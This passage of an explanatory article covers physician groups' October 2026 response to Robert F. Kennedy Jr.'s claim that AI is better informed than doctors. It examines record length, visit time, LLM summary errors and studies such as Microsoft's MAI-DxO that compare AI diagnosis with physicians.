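# Physician groups' reply to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on whether AI is better informed than doctors (October 2026)

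## What Kennedy said and how the physician groups answered

On 29 September 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, told an audience in Washington that AI can give a patient a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The next day the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies issued a joint statement arguing that claims of this kind diminish physicians' expertise and put patients' trust at risk.

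Most American doctors were already using AI. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, an article in the trade magazine *Medical Economics* (Littrell, 2026), reports that 81 per cent of the nearly 1,700 physicians in an AMA survey said they used AI in their work, more than double the share in 2023. So the dispute was about how AI compares with a doctor, and how a senior official affects patients' trust by making that comparison in public, rather than whether AI belongs in medicine.

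Kennedy's remark mattered largely because he heads the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Within HHS, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices, including some medical software, companies may sell. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), also part of HHS, runs public insurance for older, disabled and poorer Americans, so its payment rules shape what hospitals and clinics do. HHS also writes rules on patients' access to their electronic records. The states, not HHS, license doctors, and a speech by Kennedy cannot settle what a court will treat as negligent care. His remark changed no rule, but it did indicate where the department might go. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, reported for the Associated Press that Medicare officials had been talking with several companies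 that make medical chatbots.

### The remark

Kennedy also leads a political movement, "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), and built a following among Americans who worry about the influence of companies that make vaccines, drugs, processed food and pesticides. The movement held its first summit in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance sat down with Kennedy there, praised him for questioning established science, and said that often in history "all the experts were wrong".

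The two men repeated the format in 2026. Their conversation ran from 5:00 to 5:30 p.m. and closed a full day at the Waldorf Astoria hotel, according to the MAHA Summit's *Agenda & Speakers* (2026). The organiser was MAHA Center Inc., a nonprofit that Perrone describes as one of several groups run by Kennedy's associates. The centre says it does not coordinate with any government body in planning the event, though the speakers included the acting head of the FDA and the head of CMS. AI companies, some of them sponsors, also took part. Anthropic's head of healthcare sat on a panel just after lunch, and OpenAI's head of government sales, Felipe Millon, sat on another at 2:55 p.m. Before Kennedy came on stage, Millon told the summit that going without a second opinion from AI amounts to malpractice.

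The organisers streamed the event, and a recording is on YouTube. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a hostile commentary by an advocacy group, links to the recording and prints the central passage. Kennedy began by saying that medical records are long and appointments are short, and that AI can review what a doctor has no time to read. After some words that the commentary omits, he compared AI with "any doctor in the country". He told Vance that HHS wants Americans to have their full medical record on their phones and to use AI to understand it. He also described a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who he said thought it malpractice for a doctor not to check with AI.

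Kennedy added a political argument to this practical one about records and time. He said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them "fact check their own medical advice", and that public officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. Perrone, who reported these remarks, notes that the audience was there by invitation only. A doctor might accept the practical argument and welcome software that reads old records, but still resent hearing it presented as a way to free people from doctors.

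The AI under discussion was mostly the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Developers build an LLM by running enormous amounts of text through a program and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. They then train it further, partly on people's judgments of its answers, to respond to questions in ordinary language. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer versions for health questions. Perrone writes that these are trained on thousands of peer-reviewed medical papers and professional guidelines, along with feedback from doctors. They can also analyse a user's own medical records.

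An LLM therefore draws on what it learned about medicine in training and on what the user supplies about the case, such as an uploaded record, a list of symptoms, or answers to follow-up questions. An LLM on a phone cannot press on an abdomen, and an uploaded record will not show that a patient stopped taking a drug if nobody wrote it down.

### From "better informed" to "better"

Kennedy said AI was "better informed" than doctors, but some who repeated the remark worded it differently. *RFK Jr Announcing That AI Is Now Better Than Human Doctors* (Landymore, 2026), published by the technology site Futurism on 30 September, left "informed" out of its headline but kept Kennedy's phrase in the summary beneath. Littrell kept "better informed" in the headline, but in the line below it, the physician groups object to AI being cast as "smarter than physicians". CBS News kept the original wording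 in a video title.

Being better than a doctor means performing better, and showing that takes different evidence from showing that a program is better informed. Suppose a patient's record contains an eleven-year-old note of a dangerous reaction to penicillin. A program that has processed the whole record can bring up the note, while a hurried doctor may miss it. The program is then better informed on that point, but whether it recommends the right antibiotic, or rightly recommends none, is a question of performance. Researchers can test whether a program is better informed by comparing what information it and the doctor each had and took in. To compare performance, they need both to decide the same cases, and then they have to grade the decisions or track what happened to the patients. Neither result guarantees the other, because a doctor with six minutes and half the facts is often right,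 and a program may weigh the full facts badly.

The framing of the remark shifted again in mid-October, when Defend Public Health quoted it under a heading that said Kennedy wants people to see a chatbot and not their doctor. The quoted passage does not go that far. Kennedy spoke of a second opinion, which implies a first, and described a patient who already has an appointment. His talk of tyranny gave critics some reason to hear a call to bypass doctors, but that reading is an inference from his tone and the rest of the speech.

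### The joint statement

Six organisations signed. The American Academy of Family Physicians represents family doctors, who treat patients of every age. The American Academy of Pediatrics represents doctors who treat children, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists represents those who look after pregnancy, childbirth and women's reproductive health. The American College of Physicians (ACP) represents internists, who specialise in the general medical care of adults, and the American College of Surgeons represents surgeons. The AMA takes in doctors from all fields and describes itself as the only medical association that brings together more than 190 state and specialty societies. Membership is voluntary, so even together the six groups do not speak for every American physician. But family doctors, paediatricians and internists hold most of the short office visits that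 Kennedy was talking about.

The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) uses "augmented" rather than "artificial" in its title as a matter of policy. The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, uses "augmented intelligence" for a way of thinking about AI that stresses its assistive role. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) explains that designers should build AI to enhance human intelligence, not replace it. In June 2024, the ACP similarly recommended limiting AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions and preferred the word "augmented" because the tools ought to assist clinicians, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

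Both phrases shorten to "AI", so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other. Kennedy was praising a chatbot that a patient can consult, if need be against the doctor, while the six groups praise software that supports a physician's judgment. The two medical definitions also differ slightly. The AMA wrote "human intelligence" without specifying whose, so a chatbot that helps a patient follow her own record might well qualify. The ACP wrote of clinicians, so the same chatbot fits its definition less easily.

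According to Littrell, the groups objected mainly to the portrayal of AI as inherently better informed than physicians and to the suggestion that physicians cannot be trusted to make clinical decisions unless they consult AI first. Such claims, the groups wrote, "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". The first claim closely matches Kennedy's comparison, although "inherently" is stronger than anything in the passage quoted from him. The second fits Millon's remarks about malpractice and those Kennedy attributed to Altman.

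The groups object to the effect of making such claims. In the sentences that Littrell quotes, they do not call the comparison false or offer evidence about how much a doctor or an LLM knows. A defender of Kennedy can therefore answer that a statement may be true even if it lowers people's trust in doctors, and that patients are entitled to hear it. The groups' position is stronger if the comparison is wrong, or so loose that listeners will take it to mean more than the evidence supports. They needed to argue one or the other, and the next part of their text partly does so.

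The groups said that physicians "evaluate patients in context", with years of training and experience. They said physicians ask questions, learn what the particular patient needs, use professional judgment and "take responsibility for the care they provide". Very little of this is about possessing information. The groups seem to be arguing that "better informed" is the wrong measure, because a doctor's worth lies mostly in finding out what the record leaves out, making decisions and answering for them. The argument is reasonable, but the point about asking questions is weaker than the point about responsibility. A chatbot can also ask questions, and how well it does so can be tested, whereas better answers would not by themselves make a model answerable to a patient or a court.

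The groups also concede a good deal. Physicians have long embraced technologies that improve care, they wrote, and AI has "tremendous potential to provide new tools and insights". The AMA's survey figures suggest that this is more than politeness. In the same survey, 85 per cent of the physicians wanted a say in how their own practice adopts AI. That is close to the groups' overall position, which is to accept the tools but involve doctors in choosing them.

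The groups' requests are much vaguer. They say patient safety, physicians' expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" must guide how developers build AI and how people use it, and they want everyone to "move carefully" and get the matter right. In the sentences Littrell quotes, they name no law, no test that a product should pass and no clinical task that AI should avoid, so a company could agree with all of them without changing its chatbot. This is not surprising, since six large organisations had to approve the text within about a day. In responding to Kennedy, the groups applied a position that the AMA had already set out more definitely elsewhere. In August the AMA published a framework in which, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), it insists that doctors remain central to patient care. In a press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment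 physicians but don't call it doctor*, it distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine.

The groups also complained about people who pit physicians against technology or suggest that AI should replace physicians' expertise. That complaint fits others better than Kennedy, who had spoken of a second opinion. Littrell recounts that earlier in September the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone would probably do better than doctors at the cognitive parts of medicine. Landi (2026) noted in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare that, in the same week as the summit, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI can already perform a sizeable share of American outpatient care (care without a hospital stay).

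The statement named no one, but its timing and the phrase "better informed" leave little doubt that Kennedy's appearance prompted it, and the trade press treated it as an answer to him. Naming no one let the groups answer the Secretary, OpenAI and the advocates of AI-only care in one text, and avoid a personal fight with the official who oversees Medicare. The drawback was that nobody in particular had to reply.

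The sources differ by a day on when the groups released the statement. Littrell gives 30 September, the day after the summit. The American College of Physicians (ACP) dates its page 1 October and describes the statement as issued "today". Most likely, the groups released it on 30 September and the ACP posted its copy the next day. Littrell's article is dated 1 October, with a later timestamp of 3 October, and Landi's followed on 2 October.

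### Replies

As far as is known, Kennedy, his department and OpenAI have not publicly answered the joint statement. Altman's reported remark and Millon's remark both came before it, so neither was a response.

HHS did respond to a different critic, Emanuel, and its response is the closest thing to an official explanation of what Kennedy meant. Emanuel, a cancer specialist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of the *JAMA* paper, told Perrone that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". He argued that AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, so a patient who turns to it to escape the experts still gets medical expertise. Emanuel rates AI's abilities more highly than the AMA does. His criticism also raises a point against Kennedy that the six groups did not, which is that if an LLM is well informed, it is largely because physicians and scientists wrote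 down what they had learned.

Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for HHS, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of AI. She said Kennedy wants Americans to have more control over their health data, and wants AI to help them understand and question that data, compare it with the evidence, and "make better decisions with their doctors". She added that AI would let doctors work faster and leave them more time for patients.

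Hilliard's version is much milder than the speech. It omits the reference to tyranny and the claim to be better informed than any doctor in the country, and it keeps a role for doctors, who would have more time. The six groups could have agreed with most of it. But Hilliard did not withdraw the comparison, and Perrone's article, published on 6 October, reports no correction from Kennedy.

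## What it means to be better informed than a doctor

In his practical argument, Kennedy said that a patient's record may run to a thousand pages and that the patient gets six minutes with a doctor. He concluded that AI is better informed because it can review the whole record in that time and the doctor cannot. Researchers have measured the length of both records and visits, and the figures support Kennedy better than his critics might expect. His argument is weak because the conclusion covers more kinds of information than the premises do.

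### Six minutes and a thousand pages

A typical American primary care visit lasts longer than six minutes. Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, timed 8.1 million primary care visits from 2017, using the time stamps from when physicians opened and closed the examination in the record software. The median physician averaged 18.9 minutes per patient, and a quarter averaged 14.1 minutes or less.

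Doctors spend very little of that time reading, however. Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observed 23 clinicians in the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for veterans. In-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, of which clinicians spent 2.8 minutes reviewing the chart. They spent another ten minutes per half-day session reading charts between visits, or roughly two minutes a patient. Most of the 302 US physicians surveyed for *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools* (2025) reported spending three to ten minutes in the record before a visit. Six minutes is therefore too short for the length of a visit, but it is about right for the time a doctor spends with the record, which is the relevant figure for the argument.

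A thousand-page patient record is long but plausible. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words in the notes available to emergency doctors at a large Wisconsin health system. In 2022 the median visit came with 359 notes and 58,662 words, which is about 117 pages at 500 words a page. A thousand pages would hold half a million words, and only about 4 per cent of visits came with notes longer than 561,000 words. At 250 words a page, the share of visits with more than a thousand pages would be higher, but still under 19 per cent. The researchers didn't count laboratory results, imaging reports or notes from other health systems, so a full printout would be longer. Six per cent of visits came with no earlier notes.

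Kennedy could have made his argument with the median set of notes, which would take nearly four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Doctors cope by reading only a sample of the notes, which emergency physicians call a "chart biopsy". The argument is weaker against a family doctor who has treated the patient for fifteen years, because that doctor wrote many of the notes.

Whether AI can review the whole record depends on the product. An LLM takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the largest number it can handle at once. On Patterson's counts, a half-million-word record comes to roughly 840,000 tokens, and some current models have windows of a million. But hospitals do not always pay to use the full window. Clinicians in Duke University's health system use a tool called Scout to search and summarise a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use,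 and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task covering a patient's entire history cost $3.70 on average, against $0.49 for one covering the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the all-time option and replaced it with a two-year one.

### Three kinds of information

A good decision about a patient draws on general medical knowledge, the patient's record, and information that comes only from talking to the patient or examining her. How much of this an AI system has depends on where it runs.

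| Setting | General medical knowledge | The patient's record | What only conversation or examination reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given a typed question | Broad | Only what the patient remembers and types | Whatever the patient volunteers or answers; no examination |
| Chatbot connected to the patient's records | Broad | Whatever the connected hospitals and clinics supply | Whatever the patient volunteers or answers; no examination |
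| Tool inside a hospital's record system | Broad, though the hospital may limit its use | Usually the fullest version, sometimes with other hospitals' notes | Nothing until a clinician enters it |

Kennedy's claim is well supported for general knowledge, since no doctor has absorbed the literature of every specialty. But his premises concern only recorded information. They give no reason to think AI has more of the information that comes from talking to and examining a patient, where the doctor usually has the advantage.

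AI also tends to have the fullest access to the record when no patient is talking to it. Scout answers a clinician's question about one patient's chart and cites a source for each claim, but Duke does not have it diagnose or recommend treatment. A Duke doctor who uses Scout has both the search results and the patient in the room. Kennedy compared AI that has the record with a doctor who has no such help, but "any doctor in the country" includes the Duke doctors who use Scout.

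### How well LLMs use a long record

The best support for Kennedy's claim comes from Stanford, where clinicians can question a patient's record through a tool called ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a lymph node biopsy in which doctors could say only that the tumour was malignant, even after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR then found the crucial fact in the patient's record, a diagnosis made elsewhere. The doctors sent the case to a skin pathologist and reached a definite answer.

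The same tool also makes mistakes. Shah's team took 719 summaries that clinicians had requested in late 2025 and checked each factual claim against the record. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). Half had at most one error of either kind. Most of the errors the team reviewed from an earlier pilot involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care.

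Duke's results look better. Yeh and colleagues describe a randomised trial from late 2025 in which clinicians in seven specialties did tasks with and without Scout. Scout cut the time per task by 37.6 per cent, accuracy was no worse, and answers were more complete. A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabricated content. The trial measured whether clinicians found and assembled the information in the chart, but it did not track patient outcomes.

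Studies comparing LLMs' summaries with doctors' have had mixed results. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians rate pairs of one-sentence summaries for 99 visits without knowing which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The LLM scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.40 for the physicians, and also scored higher for completeness. But the raters checked both summaries only against a packet of earlier notes averaging 5,600 words, so a detail the original physician had learned at the bedside could have looked like an error. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), blinded clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. They found the LLM's versions about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but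 less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the LLM's in 85.3 per cent.

Omissions are more worrying than false statements, which a reader can check, because nothing prompts the reader to look for missing information. Ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried a summary tool built into the hospital's records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) counted 46 complaints of missing information in the physicians' comments on 147 summaries, and five of hallucinated or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note given to the tool mentioned it. The tool ran on a 2023 model with a context window of only 8,192 tokens, a limit that newer models have removed.

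A larger context window does not ensure that a model will use the information in it. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on 1,500 multiple-choice decisions drawn from the real records of 976 pregnant patients at a hospital in Shanghai. The models answered each question under three conditions: with only the relevant facts, with all the records from that day, and with the full history up to that point. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered 79.1 per cent correctly with only the relevant facts, 67.1 per cent with the day's records, and 68.7 per cent with the full history, which contained the same relevant facts. Months of extra history therefore added less than two points to its score with a single day's records. All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the relevant facts alone, often failing to use information they had been given, and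 accuracy fell as records grew longer. These were small or fast models, and the strongest ones may lose less accuracy.

Looking up a fact seems easier than basing a decision on one. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested LLMs on questions about patients' records. The score of one of the best, Llama 3.1 70B, fell only from 96.4 per cent on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8 per cent on the longest. Even the longest records had fewer than 27,000 tokens, a small fraction of Kennedy's thousand pages.

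Part of the remedy is choosing what information the model gets. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of supplying a long patient history to four open models. More history did not reliably improve the answers, but the method of selecting relevant evidence mattered a good deal. Supplying only recent history worked worst when the relevant evidence was old. Xiang's team got its best results from a program that first identified what the decision depended on and then searched the record for it, roughly as a careful doctor reads a chart.

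### Errors already in the record

All these tests treat the record as correct. If a chart lists a disease the patient never had, Shah's method counts a summary that repeats it as accurate, and one that leaves it out might look incomplete. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization* (Lee, Vogt and Kumar, 2024) describes the diagnosis codes in records as often plagued with errors and misdiagnoses.

Suppose a doctor orders a brain scan to rule out epilepsy, and a clerk enters the code for epilepsy to justify the test. The scan is normal, but the code stays in the record. A later doctor copies "history of epilepsy" into a note, and others copy it into theirs. An LLM that processes the record finds epilepsy in a dozen places and is likely to repeat it. A citation helps a clinician trace the claim to its source, but it proves only that the entry exists. The patient could correct the mistake if anybody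 asked whether she had ever had a seizure.

AI can also add errors. Many doctors now use software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report prepared for an AMA meeting, warns that these documentation tools can put factual mistakes into the record. If the doctor signs the draft without catching a mistake, the next LLM to process the chart receives it as part of an ordinary note. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), a test on simulated primary care records, includes an AI summary that said a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was raised because the diabetes had worsened, a plausible explanation that a later reader could act on. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

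### A reaction on page 700

Suppose a 68-year-old woman wants something stronger for a painful knee. An obvious choice is naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. On page 700 of her record, a note from nine years ago describes her throat swelling after she took ibuprofen, a closely related drug. For the past week her stools have been black, which can mean bleeding in the stomach, but she blames her iron tablets and has told no one. Either the past reaction or the black stools would be a strong reason not to give her naproxen.

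The note on page 700 is the kind of fact Kennedy had in mind. A doctor with a few minutes will probably miss it unless somebody copied the reaction into the patient's allergy list. A chatbot connected to her records could find it if those records include the hospital's old notes. A chatbot that sees only her typed question has to rely on what she remembers. A hospital tool limited to the last two years of records would miss the note, however capable the model.

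A search of the patient's medical record will not reveal her black stools. A doctor who asks about stomach trouble before prescribing an anti-inflammatory may hear about them, but a rushed doctor may not ask. A chatbot can also ask, and it isn't rushed by other patients waiting. If the patient dismisses the question, a doctor may still notice that she is pale, take her pulse and send blood for testing.

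If the chatbot has found the note and the doctor has heard about the stools, each has one fact that the other lacks, and either fact would be enough to prevent the harm. Counting pages can't show which is better informed, because the chatbot may have taken in 999 more pages than the doctor and still lack the fact that matters that day.

### From information to decisions

Kennedy's argument shows that an LLM with access to a patient's long record will often bring up facts that a doctor who does not know her has missed. That is a good reason to have an LLM search the record, but it does not show that AI is better informed than any doctor in the country or that the advice that follows is right.

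In Xiang's study, the best model still chose the wrong answer about one time in five, even when the researchers picked out the relevant facts and removed everything else. The Digital Medicine Society likewise reports that models scoring 84 to 90 per cent on tests of medical knowledge score 45 to 69 per cent on tests of clinical decisions. Newer models may have narrowed that difference.

Doctors have the same trouble. Neprash and colleagues found that 55.7 per cent of visits for colds and similar infections ended with an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. Nearly all of those physicians must have known that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. The rate was only about a tenth of a percentage point lower for each extra minute a visit lasted. The researchers suggest that a prescription can be a quick fix or a way out of a tense conversation. A program that advised against the antibiotic would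 have made the better decision with no more information than the physician had.

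## Studies that compare AI with doctors

When researchers give an AI system and a group of doctors the same cases, the AI now usually makes more correct diagnoses. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that leading models score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations. The AI's lead ranges from about a dozen percentage points to more than sixty. Better models explain part of that variation. Much of the rest comes from how researchers design the study: which cases they use, which doctors they recruit, whether the doctors may look things up, and what counts as a right answer.

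### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

On 22 October 2026, about three weeks after Kennedy's remark, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of generalist physicians with the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), an LLM instructed to work like a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint released by Microsoft researchers before journal review, had introduced the system. A single LLM plays five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The other three argue against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests that would reveal little, and check the panel's work for consistency. The system then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

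Many earlier tests presented the whole case at once, with the useful findings already selected. Microsoft's test requires the doctor or AI to ask for them. Each case opens with two or three sentences describing a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. A separate LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If the doctor or AI orders a test that the file does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "not available" had tipped people off that they were on the wrong track. Another LLM, the judge, then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

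ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports the results of the *Science* paper. The researchers used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2 per cent of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians scored 46.8 per cent. It also tended to collect more information about a patient's background before ordering tests.

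EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version of MAI-DxO tuned to save money scored 81 per cent on the journal cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. No hospital has made this saving in practice. In the 2025 version of the test, Nori and colleagues assumed a cost of $300 for each simulated visit and took most test prices from one large American health system's price list. Such estimates are useful for identifying an AI that orders every available scan, but much less useful for predicting a bill.

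It is uncertain how much of MAI-DxO's performance comes from its five-role panel. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, argues that most of the accuracy comes from the underlying LLM. The preprint's figures support that view. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, solved 78.6 per cent of the journal cases on its own and between 80 and 85.5 per cent as part of MAI-DxO. The panel had a larger effect on spending, cutting the estimated cost of a case from $7,850 to $2,397 at about the same accuracy. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

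Microsoft built the AI, designed the test and ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the outcome. The design therefore deserves a close look, and the preprint describes it in enough detail for outsiders to criticise.

### Tests on real emergency records

Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared AI with doctors in a study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. One of the experiments used real cases from Beth Israel's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded diagnoses at three points, from the patient's first assessment on arrival to hospital admission. The model was OpenAI's o1, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). OpenAI had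 released it in 2024, so it was already old when the study appeared.

In the early cases, when little information was available, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67 per cent of the time. Physicians did so roughly 50 to 55 per cent of the time, according to a *Science* news story that Human Progress quotes. This lead is smaller than Microsoft's but in some ways more impressive, because nobody chose the cases for their interest to specialists and the records came from the untidy first hours of care.

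The researchers stress that the test used only text. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports their warning that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. For example, a doctor reading notes about a breathless patient cannot hear her breathing. Both o1 and the doctors worked under this limit, but it probably disadvantaged the doctors more, since examining people is a large part of their training. The hospital had also finished treating these patients before the experiment, so o1's answers could not affect them.

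A third study, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an AI agent called MIRA on records from MIMIC-IV, a public research database that also comes from Beth Israel. The test covered only eight diseases, most of them common emergencies. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge code in 88.9 per cent of 574 cases. On a subset of 311 cases, the researchers compared MIRA with four board-certified physicians and then with a mixed group of two senior doctors and four trainees, and they describe its diagnoses as physician-level. Two of the best tests on real records therefore draw on the patients of a single Boston teaching hospital, so they don't show that an LLM would do as well with the thinner notes of a rural clinic.

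### How the design changes the result

The table compares Microsoft's results with those from Brodeur's emergency cases. AI's lead over doctors shrinks as the conditions get closer to ordinary medical work, although the last row also differs in the model tested and the grading method.

| Comparison | AI correct | Doctors correct | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
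| MAI-DxO, journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| MAI-DxO, emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| OpenAI's o1, early emergency cases | about 67% | 50–55% | 12–17 points |

Access to reference works accounts for the difference between the top two rows. When Microsoft first publicised MAI-DxO in June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that 21 practising physicians had averaged 20 per cent. As Stanford HAI notes, those physicians worked without their usual tools. This was a poor model of practice, because doctors who are unsure look things up or call a colleague. Microsoft's newer study allowed textbooks and online references in one condition. The doctors' score on the journal cases rose from 22 to 36 per cent, which removed less than a quarter of the AI's lead.

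Those cases are deliberately very hard. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes them for teaching, and many involve diseases that a family doctor might never see. American medical students are taught to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats, meaning that they should consider common diseases before rare ones. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, an article about the 2025 results, asked whether Microsoft had tested for "finding zebras, not recognising horses". MAI-DxO did about as well on the emergency cases as on the journal cases, which partly answers that objection. Its lead narrowed because the doctors scored about eleven points higher on the emergency cases.

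Neither set tests how well an AI recognises that a patient has nothing serious. Suppose a thousand people visit a clinic with headaches and two of them have a brain tumour. Journal cases show whether a doctor or an AI would find those two, but not how many of the other 998 either would send for a scan, or how many harmless spots on those scans would lead to an operation. Microsoft's emergency cases were patients admitted to hospital, so they too probably exclude most of the people an emergency doctor examines and sends home. The cost estimates penalise needless testing somewhat, but only in patients who turn out to be ill.

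Even among common emergencies, an AI's measured accuracy depends on which diseases researchers include in the test. MIRA was right in 146 of 148 appendicitis cases (98.6 per cent) but in 72.4 per cent of pneumonia cases.

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, and EconoTimes notes that the comparison included no specialist teams. This seems fair for the emergency cases, because a generalist is often the first doctor such a patient sees. It seems less fair for the journal cases, because a generalist would normally refer a baffling case, and a kidney specialist might recognise a rare kidney disease at once. A defender of the comparison can reply that many patients wait months for a specialist and have only a generalist in the meantime. That is a reasonable reply, but it supports a claim about the doctor a patient can actually get, and Kennedy's claim was about any doctor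 in the country.

An average score from very few doctors is a poor basis for comparison. In *AgentClinic*, a test in which older LLMs interviewed a simulated patient, three physicians averaged 54 per cent, plus or minus 28.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1 per cent and GPT-4 scored 51.6, so whether the AI did better or worse could depend on which of the three physicians it was compared with. The MIRA researchers handled this problem more carefully. They added trainees to one of their groups because German emergency departments usually have that mix of staff, so the group represents the care a patient there would receive better than a group of only senior doctors would.

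Some studies combine design choices that favour the AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a test in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 rare diseases and were not allowed to consult references. An LLM's broad training data helps most with rare diseases, which are also the cases where doctors most need references. Such a test can show that an LLM would be useful to an orthopaedic specialist, but it provides little evidence of how the two compare in routine practice.

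### What counts as a right answer

Studies differ in how close a diagnosis must be to count as correct. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's test, the judge scored each answer from one to five and counted four or five as correct. A four meant the answer named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. A three, which counted as a failure, meant the answer put the disease in the right general category but got its cause or location badly wrong. Brodeur's emergency result also counts a "very close" diagnosis as correct. McDuff, Schaekermann and others at Google graded more generously in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025). According to Nori and colleagues, they gave the model the full case and asked for a list of possible diseases. An AI can pass such a test with the right disease seventh on its list, whereas MAI-DxO had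 to give a single answer.

The use of an LLM as the judge is a possible weakness, particularly because the 2025 judge, o3, also ran inside the best version of MAI-DxO. Microsoft's own physicians checked the judge by grading 112 of the diagnoses themselves, half from the AI and half from doctors. They disagreed with it on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports on a separate project in which an automated grader agreed with a panel of physicians on 167 of 181 cases. Grading errors at this rate could move a score by several points but could not produce a lead of 47 points.

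The official answer may be wrong. Journal cases usually end with strong evidence, but hospital records end with a discharge code, which can be mistaken, like the epilepsy code that stays in a record after a normal scan. When the physicians in the on-premise study rechecked their 181 cases, they found that the AI's diagnosis disagreed with the record but was reasonable in 4.4 per cent of them. An AI loses marks in such a case even if its diagnosis is right. Doctors taking the same test would too, so errors in the codes affect both sides' scores more than they affect the comparison.

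Much medical work has no single right answer. OpenAI's HealthBench therefore checks an AI's reply to a health conversation against a list, written by physicians, of what a good reply should include and avoid. Its HealthBench Professional applies the same approach to the work that clinicians bring to a chatbot. These tests cover explaining, advising and drafting, which diagnostic tests don't measure. But they grade only the written reply, which can satisfy every item on the list and still be wrong because the patient forgot to mention a symptom. OpenAI also makes the models it tests this way, so it has the same conflict of interest as Microsoft.

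### The objection to simulated cases

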